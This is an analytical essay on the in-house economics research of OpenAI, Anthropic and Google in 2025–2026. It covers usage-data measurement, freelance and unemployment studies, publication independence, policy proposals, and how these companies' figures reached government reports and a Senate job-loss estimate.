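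For high-risk jobs, Richmond recommends early-warning systems, retraining and help with moving to other work. For jobs that will reorganize, the recommendations are staffing standards and professional guidance. For jobs that could grow, the advice is to change public procurement and what insurers reimburse, and for the rest it is mainly to improve statistics. The advice on growing jobs suits OpenAI best, since it would help schools and clinics pay for services built on AI. But staffing standards could reduce what an employer saves by buying AI, so the advice does not only serve OpenAI's interests. Richmond also refers readers to OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, whose proposals include a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day week, according to Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy*.

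Both the report and the summary stress that the groups are not forecasts of job losses. That is fair, but a legislator who reads that 18 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation will probably remember the figure as a forecast.

### What the 2026 usage data measure

OpenAI's regular data series, OpenAI Signals, covers only individual accounts on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, according to the company's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The workplace figures for the first quarter also leave out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. So a fall in programming's share of messages would not mean people were using AI less for programming.

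The work series uses different accounts. For the first report, in July, the team sampled messages from American users who had given a department and role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. ChatGPT classified each message by task, and no person read the messages. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that 61.5 percent of work messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8 percent concerned the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent concerned another occupation. When generic tasks are excluded, 43.5 percent of the remaining messages concerned another occupation, the figure that OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives near the beginning.

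That summary describes a salesperson who explores a customer dataset that might once have gone to an analyst. The salesperson's job has expanded and the analyst has lost a task, but the messages contain nothing about the analyst. They also can't show whether the salesperson got the analysis right, or whether anybody would have done it without AI.

A second report in September followed about 6,200 workers. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried made up 13.1 percent of their AI work in April and 25.9 percent in July, according to *OpenAI最新研究* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Part of that rise may come from the measure itself, because the longer researchers follow someone, the more tasks that person has already tried. In a better comparison, between similar workers, 23.6 percent of those who had used AI for a particular outside task one month did so the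 next, against 8.4 percent of those who had not. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) suggests that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same. That is possible, but the workers may also just have more to do for the same pay.

On October 26, the team published its most useful release for outsiders, a file covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) invites researchers to download the file and match it to other economic data, which they can do without asking OpenAI's permission or showing it the results. But the file again covers only consumer use.

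Pamela Mishkin, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and led the economics team for a time, left in May 2026. Although she had pushed OpenAI to share more usage data, she told Tiku that it can't reveal whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. "Watching a company redesign its entire workflow to eliminate that worker will," she said. Usage data could even show a fall in use when a company replaces its translators with an automated system, because the translators would stop sending messages and the system would probably run on OpenAI's business services, which the consumer data leave out. Mishkin also thought that AI companies pay too much attention to a future in which machines do every job, and too little to AI making jobs worse or giving employers an excuse to restructure.

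### The freelance study with Upwork

Freelance work is a good place to look for AI's early effects, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off. On November 10, OpenAI and Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, published a study of the jobs clients post there. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* page for the study emphasizes shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

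AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other postings in the same line of work and month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on an Indian business site. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The budget and hours figures come from different contracts, so they can't be combined to calculate a change in hourly pay. Posted prices are also not what freelancers take home, and the study includes no claim that AI caused any of the differences.

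A comparison of budgets also omits jobs that clients never post, such as a brochure that someone used to pay a writer $200 for and now asks ChatGPT to write.

Other researchers have looked for that loss. Brookings described a study in which freelancers in more exposed occupations got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after new AI tools came out. *AI's First Substitution*, by the in-house economists at Ramp, a company that handles business spending, compared what firms paid freelance marketplaces and AI providers from 2021 to 2025 and found that spending shifted from the marketplaces to the AI providers. UCLA Anderson Review reported on a study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers which suggests that clients now treat them as more interchangeable, so stronger credentials may be worth less. These findings are consistent with the OpenAI study, since freelancers who win AI projects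 can do well while others lose work, but a reader who sees only the larger budgets will miss those losses.

Upwork is also an OpenAI customer, and in April 2026 it built its marketplace into ChatGPT (The Letter Two, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*, 2026). Both companies gain if people believe that AI creates freelance work.

### The dispute over publication

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the usage study he co-wrote came out. In an internal farewell message, he wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on WIRED's reporting. WIRED's sources said that at least one other economist had left and that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about harms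 such as job losses. Cunningham went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had also complained about limits on publishing when he left in October 2024, though he attributed them to how many people now scrutinized the company's releases.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied to Cunningham internally that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. But he wrote that the company was not only a research institution, and because it also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team's analysis covered disruption as well as benefits.

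Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a paper that OpenAI blocked or a result that it changed, and the claim about reluctance comes from anonymous sources. Friedlander was right that the program has grown, as its 2026 output shows, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a company can publish more and still hold back the findings that hurt it. Kwon's reply is more revealing, because it seems to accept that OpenAI's economists can't publish quite as university economists would. According to Tiku, Chatterji defended the team's speed in July 2026, writing that publishing quickly helps policymakers and business leaders while they can still make decisions.

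### The Exchange and the economists in residence

In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the Economic Research Exchange, which supports outside economists studying AI's effects. It is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's planned economics lab. Each project gets a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. Some of the ten suggested topics could embarrass the company, including job displacement, market concentration and who is not benefiting from AI.

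OpenAI chooses the projects. Its request for proposals (OpenAI, 2026) names no outside panel, and the first criterion is relevance to the economics team's priorities. OpenAI also decides which data each project may use and will never share conversations, which protects users. The researchers, not OpenAI's staff, must do the analysis, but another economist who doubted a finding would need OpenAI's permission to check it.

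The terms on publication are vague. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and "coordinate" any publication through OpenAI's review path. The review's stated purposes are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context." Privacy and legal compliance are good reasons for a company to read a draft, but "appropriate context" is loose enough that a company could use it to ask for a different emphasis or another month of revisions.

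OpenAI called all these terms preliminary, and the contract that researchers sign is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company may delay or block a paper. This matters to readers because a right of review cut trust by about half in the survey by Barrios and colleagues. OpenAI could also have been clearer about what it wants. Reviewers for its separate grants for research on teenagers and AI must consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, regardless of whether those findings favor AI companies. The Exchange's criteria include rigor and credible evidence but not this requirement.

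By August the company had picked 14 projects. The researchers include Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Edward Miguel of Berkeley, according to OpenAI's list of collaborators. The list also includes three economists in residence: Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. They work at OpenAI part-time, leading their own projects and contributing to the team's. Three doctoral students are visiting researchers. OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays the residents, which data they can see or who reviews their papers.

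### How the program compares with the predictions

OpenAI has published findings that a company concerned only with its image might have withheld. Its framework puts 42 percent of American jobs in groups where employment could fall. In its October workforce blueprint, OpenAI (2025) cited Stanford evidence of harm to early-career workers, reported that models already matched professionals on about half of the tasks tested, and said that some jobs would disappear.

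Such findings can also serve as advertising, so the less dramatic ones are more credible. OpenAI sells AI to employers, so it has little to gain from reporting that almost three-quarters of ChatGPT use had nothing to do with work, that AI-related freelance jobs pay barely more per hour, or that unemployment has risen most where AI should matter least.

The choice of topics fits the first prediction, that bias will lie more in what the companies study than in false numbers. The reports cover what people do with ChatGPT, how quickly they adopt it and which new tasks they take on. None of those described here counts workers who lost jobs to OpenAI's products, although OpenAI sells to the employers who would know. The team writes in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* that it studies layoffs as well as growth, and that a small group inside an AI lab can't answer every question. The team's emphasis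 is close to Brad Lightcap's public view that the company had no evidence of mass losses of entry-level jobs. He may have been right, but the team's data could not have shown such losses if they had occurred.

Selective publication is harder to test from outside, though the Exchange unintentionally solves part of this problem. Its 14 projects are public, and the short ones are due to finish within six months, so anyone can count how many lead to a paper. However, a project can meet OpenAI's minimum requirement with a memo that no one outside the company has to see.

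## Anthropic's economic research

Anthropic's economists began by studying people's conversations with Claude, much as OpenAI's economists have mostly studied what people do with ChatGPT. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists also published a test for whether AI is putting people out of work. Peter McCrory, a macroeconomist who joined in about June 2025, leads the team. It belongs to the Anthropic Institute, an in-house think tank run by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

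### The Economic Index

Since February 2025 Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude. Software matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalog of the work people do in about 800 occupations. A request to fix a website's code counts as programming even if it comes from a dentist. In the first edition, Anthropic classed 37.2 percent of conversations as computer and mathematical work and 7.9 percent as office and administrative work.

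Claude classifies the anonymized transcripts used in the Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) asked it set questions about them, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user had allowed and whether Claude had succeeded. This protects users' privacy because no employee has to read their messages, but it means Claude grades its own work. The Index also separates automated use, in which someone hands over a task with little further input, from use in which the person and Claude go back and forth.

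For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week. Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Claude most often produced explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) or guidance (11 percent). Work conversations about the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those about the worst-paid third.

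People also took about 1.5 times as many turns in conversations about better-paid work. Anthropic suggested that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, AI looks more like it helps workers than replaces them. But, as with OpenAI's usage data, a firm that replaced its analysts with an automated system would disappear from these figures.

Anthropic publishes results by US state and occupation on a dashboard, last updated on June 26. Outsiders use these results; the investment firm Apollo (2026), for example, used occupations' Index scores to look for changes in wages and employment among the most exposed workers.

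The Index covers only Claude. If programmers prefer Claude and bookkeepers prefer ChatGPT, bookkeeping will look safer from AI than it is, and a study like Apollo's will repeat the mistake. Anthropic includes businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude, but not those that connect through another company's cloud service. Most of the June analysis leaves out even the direct connections, where businesses are most likely to automate work without an employee taking part. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that software connections bring in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, from the newsletter Windfall Trust. Anthropic also doesn't know what jobs the people sending the messages have, or whether anyone has lost a job.

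Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap with a survey, which it launched in April 2026 and linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents. A tenth thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing theirs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic warned that the sample is not representative. About 30 percent of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. The survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the weeks it studied, so a translator who had lost her clients and stopped using Claude would not appear.

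### A test for job losses

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, set out the test, which Anthropic published on March 5. They first gave each occupation a score called observed exposure. A task counts toward the score if OpenAI's researchers classed it as exposed in their 2023 study and if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight and collaborative use gets half. Suppose a clerk spends 50 percent of her time on data entry that Claude can do alone, 20 percent on letters that people write with Claude's help, and 30 percent on the phone:

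observed exposure = (0.5 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.6, or 60 percent

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, and data entry workers scored 67 percent. About 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, scored zero.

The second step uses the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those who scored zero. If the rate rose from 3 to 5 percent in the exposed group and from 5 to 6 percent in the other, Massenkoff and McCrory would attribute the extra one-point rise to AI. The actual gap between the groups had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

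Anthropic's researchers estimated that the test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The exposed quarter of the roughly 148 million American jobs is about 37 million workers, so one point is about 370,000 people. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) called the project an early-warning system for white-collar job losses. That is fair for very large losses, but the test could miss the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs.

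The one sign of harm was that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the chart of these figures, in which the two groups' labels were swapped, TechInformed reported.

### What Anthropic fixed in advance

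McCrory told Keynes that committing to a method in advance makes it impossible for the company to hide bad results. In March, Anthropic committed to a main outcome (unemployment), the groups to compare, the government survey to use and the formula for exposure. It also said roughly how large an effect would have to be to show up.

Massenkoff and McCrory published the method together with its first results, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, so it can constrain only how they analyze later data. They promised to repeat the analysis "periodically" but gave no dates. They also planned to add new usage data, which could change which occupations count as most exposed. Nothing obliges Anthropic to publish the next result. The better safeguard is that outsiders can run the comparison themselves, since the employment survey is public, although they still need Anthropic to keep releasing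 usage data.

Anthropic has repeated the test at least once. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, McCrory wrote in a July essay on X that newer government data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude automates, though hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year. An essay on X is quicker to publish than a paper but harder to check.

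Later studies reported less welcome findings. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., October 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. In 66 interviews for *Working with AI* (Anthropic, November 2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

Anthropic has not hidden the bad news, but most of it came from outside the main test. Unemployment is a poor measure of reduced hiring because, like OpenAI's figures, it can miss graduates who have never had a job. Some of them may also give up looking and stop counting as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledged this, so they checked young people's hiring separately. They still put unemployment first because it shows harm most directly, whereas openings in one job may offset a fall in vacancies for another. That was reasonable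 in March. Now that several studies point to hiring, Anthropic would do better to make hiring a main outcome too, and say in advance how large a fall would count.

### The June 2026 policy proposals

In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) ties what the US government should do to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier occupational licensing, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy workers when they adopt AI |
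| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | No firm proposals. Possibilities include a universal basic income, public wealth funds and taxes on capital gains or AI use |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The accounts would hold investments, possibly including shares in AI companies, that people could draw on to retrain or move.

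Anthropic's own data weakly support the first tier. The framework opens with evidence that entry-level workers in exposed jobs have seen weaker employment growth, citing a Stanford study and Massenkoff and McCrory's paper. On Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in June, McCrory agreed that an unusual hiring boom in the same jobs in 2021 could distort the comparison, and mentioned research that attributes the weaker growth to remote work. The Transcript Desk published a transcript titled *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. A Brookings review concluded that the evidence on AI and jobs is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

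For evidence on the measures themselves, Anthropic relies on outside studies, including some with less favorable results. For example, it notes that wage insurance did well in an American study but less well in Canada and Germany.

The upper tiers rest on assumptions about future AI. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. In the model, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and job prospects for knowledge workers worsen only when growth is faster than anything in economic history. Anyone who thinks such growth is likely has reason to plan for the third tier, but they can't determine how likely it is from 2026 usage data.

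The unemployment rate is also a slow trigger. Massenkoff and McCrory wanted their test to detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 percent. If nobody else lost a job, national unemployment would rise by a quarter of that increase, or 0.75 points. From June's 4.2 percent, it would reach about 5 percent, which is still in the first tier. Windfall Trust argued that hiring and labor force participation would give earlier warning. The framework also recommends that governments watch participation, wages and underemployment, but it sets no thresholds for acting on them.

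Some of the proposals suit Anthropic. Tax credits for companies that retain workers while adopting AI would lower its customers' costs, and the government would pay for nearly everything in the first two tiers. Anthropic also makes proposals that do not suit it. It asks the government to require AI companies, itself included, to report on how customers deploy their products and what happens to workers, and it lists taxes on AI use as a possibility. Windfall Trust suggested judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether it shares equity with the public when it lists on the stock market, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

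### Korinek and Jones

Anton Korinek advised Anthropic for about a year before he worked there. Anthropic (2025) announced an Economic Advisory Council on April 28, 2025, and *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) lists him among its ten members. Korinek described his role as guiding research and giving feedback on the company's economic assessments. Anthropic hired him and Chad Jones between May and July 2026. Jones also sits on a Federal Reserve task force, and Anthropic told Tiku that he does so as an independent expert.

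The framework cites three of Korinek's papers. It uses one, written with Joseph Stiglitz, to support its claim that governments should sometimes steer or stage the introduction of a disruptive technology, and its proposal to slow displacement rests on that claim. The footnotes do not mention his ties to the company. His views predate the job, so the citations are not evidence that Anthropic bought them. But a congressional aide who checked the footnotes would count him as outside support.

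Neither Anthropic nor the two economists seems to have said publicly who reads their papers before release or whether the company can block one. Korinek led the technical report behind the scenarios model, so in-house economists can evidently publish on sensitive subjects under Anthropic's name. It is less clear whether they could publish a paper the company disliked under their own names. In the January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) thank about forty people, including Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, without explaining what each contributed. Amodei may only have sent comments, but the acknowledgement shows that he can be involved in research on a subject he often speaks about.

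The pool of informed outsiders is also shrinking. The March paper thanks four economists for comments on earlier versions. By autumn, one of them, Nathan Wilmers, was the lead author of Anthropic's studies of its own workforce and its customers, and another, Anders Humlum, was part of OpenAI's research program.

### Candor or fear

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times. In May 2025 he warned about entry-level jobs and said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. In May 2026 he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people might expand the remaining tenth and produce ten times as much. A month later he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology."

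The charitable explanation is that Clark says this because he believes it, even though it does some harm to his company, which sells the product. He told Odd Lots that the technology industry had usually told only optimistic stories about its inventions, that this had failed with social media, and that AI companies should report the negatives as well. He also said that the law should eventually require companies to disclose such information, which suggests that he isn't trying to control the story.

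David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He was objecting to state AI laws, which the Trump administration opposed, and to an essay by Clark on the dangers of advanced AI, not to job forecasts. But his argument extends to jobs, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents the economic proposals and its plan for regulating advanced AI as two sides of one challenge. Others have questioned the warnings without alleging a strategy. Minouche Shafik, an economic adviser to the British prime minister, said some technology executives and investors were amplifying a "catastrophe narrative" despite limited evidence, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Commits $200M to AI Labour Market Research*.

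The proposal that best fits Sacks's charge is the one to manage the pace of displacement. Anthropic insists that such rules apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. This is true, but a uniform limit would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever firm was ahead when it began, much as airline regulation protected established carriers. The evidence against the charge is that Anthropic would support the rule only at about 10 percent unemployment, which is a long way off, and that the AI bill it later circulated in Congress was, in Hashim's judgment, much weaker than the main one already there. A company using fear to get strict rules would probably not have written that bill. Anthropic could still be using fear to gain a say in drafting the rules, and the published record doesn't rule that out.

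The stock market listing gives Anthropic another interest, largely unrelated to regulation. It filed confidential papers for the listing nine days before its $200 million research pledge of June 10, 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). If AI can do much of the work of office employees, the market for it could be as large as their salaries. Investors may therefore see a warning about office jobs as a sign of future sales, although they would dislike any taxes or restrictions that followed. In-house economists may have a personal stake too, since AI companies can offer recruits stock options. The law requires companies that sell shares to disclose their main risks, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic tells investors about job losses with what it tells Congress.

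### Testing the predictions

OpenAI's program fits the first prediction, about the choice of topics and selective release, better than Anthropic's does. Anthropic made unemployment the main outcome of a public test, interviewed customers about layoffs and reported that it was itself hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. But like OpenAI, it has not counted the workers who lost jobs to its product. If customers agreed, it could try comparing their payrolls before and after they automated a task. The interviews are a weak substitute because they covered companies willing to talk, and managers may prefer to describe a layoff as something else.

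Anthropic's dramatic findings, like OpenAI's, also serve as advertising. The October study that reported fewer junior hires also reported more code per person, more sales per representative, and six hours of work by AI agents for every hour employees worked. McCrory's conclusion that AI has not raised unemployment is better evidence of independence, because it does little to sell Claude as a replacement for workers and runs against his chief executive's warnings.

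Anthropic's economists seem not to lean toward what its leaders say, although the Bundesbank result suggested that a company's economists would. But the disagreement is smaller than the headlines implied. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, while McCrory said only that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher because of AI a year later, so they can both be right. An Anthropic paper would contradict Amodei if it put a low probability on his forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment by 2030.

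Anthropic has also produced a high estimate of the kind officials tend to quote. McCrory told Odd Lots that current AI models, once widely adopted, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. Compounded over the decade, that is about 20 percent more output per hour. His team estimated how much time Claude saves on each task and weighted the tasks by their importance in the economy. For example, if a task takes up 1 percent of all paid work and AI halves the time it needs, output per hour rises by about half a percent.

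The 1.8 estimate assumes that the time savings in Claude conversations also hold for people who don't use Claude yet, although early users probably picked the tasks where it helps most. McCrory called the signs of faster productivity growth suggestive and pointed out that total factor productivity, a broader measure, was moving in the opposite direction. Legislators who cite the estimate will probably leave out these caveats.

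## Where AI companies' economics has entered government decisions

Company economists can set the agenda by persuading officials that a question deserves their time, supply measurements that officials use, or change the text of a rule. Influence on a rule's text is the hardest to show because one has to know what the rule would have been without the economists. By December 2026, AI companies' economists and data had clearly helped set the agenda and had played a smaller part in the measurements officials used. No binding rule on a frontier AI firm had visibly depended on their work.

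### The Senate estimate of 100 million lost jobs

In October 2025, staff for Senator Bernie Sanders, who leads the minority on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. OpenAI did not supply the figure, but the staff used its ChatGPT to produce it (Axios, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*, 2025).

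In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), Senate HELP Committee staff estimated that AI and other machines could displace 97 million workers within ten years, roughly two-thirds of American jobs. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to rate whether AI or other machines could, in that time, do each of 15,638 tasks from the Labor Department's O*NET catalog fully, partially, with a human in the loop, or not at all. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each of 774 occupations, counting core tasks double. They then converted each score into a share of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

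Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, two core tasks and one supplemental task, and a fully automatable task scores 1 and a partially automatable one 0.5. If the model rates one core task fully automatable, the other not at all, and the supplemental task partially, then:

share displaced = (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.5

On these assumptions, the occupation loses 50,000 jobs. The calculation does not account for workers who fill the freed half of their day with other work, or for customers who buy more because the price has fallen.

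The staff said they were building on the 2023 study of exposure by OpenAI's researchers, but that study covered only language models. The staff added robots and a ten-year forecast, which helps explain why they projected losses of 89 percent of jobs for fast-food workers, who top their list, and 40 percent for registered nurses. OpenAI's own jobs framework put only 18 percent of jobs at high risk. Both analyses relied on an OpenAI model, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions each put to it.

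The staff also quoted the OpenAI researchers' finding that future developments in language models could affect more than half the tasks in 46 percent of jobs, and Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs. Some coverage, such as Particle's *Senate Report Warns 100 Million U.S. Jobs at Risk*, paired the Senate figure with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations. The staff did not use GDPval in their calculation, and a model's performance on sample tasks from an occupation does not establish how many people in it will lose their jobs.

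The staff wrote that no one knows exactly what will happen and that their analysis had all the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT." Their report's title gives the 100 million figure without these caveats. The staff used the figure to argue for a tax on automation, a 32-hour week and worker-elected directors, none of which Congress has enacted. Critics of the AI industry got a memorable number from OpenAI's research and its product, and the company had no say in how they used it.

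### The White House's sources

The president's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026 and reused much of it in April for *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President. Both include a table of estimates of how much AI will raise economic output. The estimates come from academics, banks and consultancies, and none comes from an AI company. They range from about 1 percent, estimated by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, to 45 percent, the top of a range in a Bank for International Settlements paper.

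On jobs, the April chapter describes "a mixed picture" and cites three outside studies. The first found that employment was falling for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as coding and customer service. The second found no link between exposure and unemployment, and the third found that jobs had grown in some exposed sectors and shrunk in others. This fits the second prediction, that officials will rely less on company figures about jobs than on company figures about how people use AI.

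The council did cite companies to define terms and to describe the companies' own aims. It used Google Cloud's web pages to define agentic AI, which can carry out actions to reach a goal, and artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do every intellectual task a human can. Definitions can matter a great deal in a statute, but these were in a background passage, and the council noted that people dispute the definition of artificial general intelligence.

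The chapter still reached conclusions that suit the industry. The council's economists argued that AI could raise employment if lower prices attract enough new demand. OpenAI's framework for sorting jobs rests on the same idea, but the council took it from economic history and press coverage. The council also noted that AI investment had added 1.3 percent to output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates." That inference is doubtful because a burst of data center construction can end, while most of the studies in the table estimate a lasting gain. The administration already had reason to be optimistic without company economists, because it wants America to win an AI race.

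### Google's study of Gemini

Google expanded its economic research in 2026. In April, its *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* announced new research funding to give governments and others "the information required to make smart decisions." Alexander Imas joined the company soon afterward and, with 17 co-authors, wrote its first large study of how people use its Gemini models, published on July 23.

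*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April. It found work-related use in occupations that cover 88 percent of American employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21 percent of the tasks. The most quoted result was that in non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, fewer than 10 percent of conversations were attempts to automate a task from start to finish.

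Tiku noted that headlines at major news outlets repeated the conclusion that AI is helping workers, not replacing them. Allwork.Space's *Google Study Says AI Has Reached 70% Of U.S. Jobs* (2026) included the line "Isn't Replacing Workers Yet." Axios' headline, *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026), was closer to the findings.

The data are a poor guide to how far AI is replacing workers. The 10 percent figure leaves out routine work, which machines have usually taken over first. The classified data also leave out Google's enterprise products and the paid connections businesses use to build Gemini into their own software. Iscenko and colleagues listed these gaps and said the study could shed little light on entry-level hiring. They also wrote, accurately, that they had found no evidence that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale.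 But their data, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, would probably miss most of any such displacement.

A government survey gives better support for part of Google's conclusion. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* compared the study with Census Bureau survey data from November 2025 to January 2026. Among firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks, 66 percent said that AI had only assisted workers. But firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks accounted for 32 percent of employment, far below Google's figure of 88 percent. The gap arises partly because Google counts a whole occupation once it finds some use of Gemini for that occupation's tasks.

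Officials may find another of the study's numbers easier to repeat. Iscenko and colleagues wrote that if AI saved people an average of 30 minutes a week at home, the time would be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States. They did not measure the 30 minutes, whereas Uber's $6.8 billion estimate of riders' gains came from observed choices. Half an hour a week is 26 hours a year, so at $15 an hour, about 256 million people, nearly every American adult, would have to save that much time to reach $100 billion.

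David Autor of MIT and Diane Coyle of Cambridge reviewed the study. Its last author is James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and the acknowledgments thank Kent Walker, who oversees the company's policy and legal work. As with Amodei and the Anthropic Index, readers can't tell what part the executives played.

### "We Must Act Now"

Ten days before Google's study, more than 200 economists and AI researchers released a short statement with that title. They wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI toward complementing people.

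Two of the four organizers of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) had worked for AI companies. It lists Anton Korinek as "currently on leave at Anthropic," and Tom Cunningham of METR had left OpenAI the previous year. The other two were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. The signers included 16 Nobel laureates and, according to Lichtenberg's *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* also names OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

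Within two days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios (2026) attributed the breadth of agreement to a text that was "tight and vague." Among the reactions it collected, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing." He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu answered that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence was in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so steering had to come first.

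Others thought the statement too timid. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told *AI & Tech Brief* that it gave the government no principle to follow (Guggenheim, 2026). He wanted companies to design AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

The signers disagreed about how much AI would do. Acemoglu told Guggenheim that AI would definitely be able to do 10 percent of jobs or tasks within ten years, but he called Amodei's forecast for entry-level work unrealistic. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

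Officials also lacked an agreed way to measure how exposed jobs are to AI. Lichtenberg reported that Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, had compared five measures, three of which depend on an AI company's product or records. One uses records of conversations with Claude, another uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the third asks ChatGPT to grade its own usefulness. The five measures differed most for the jobs most often called at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, so an official who picks one of those three has already partly determined the answer.

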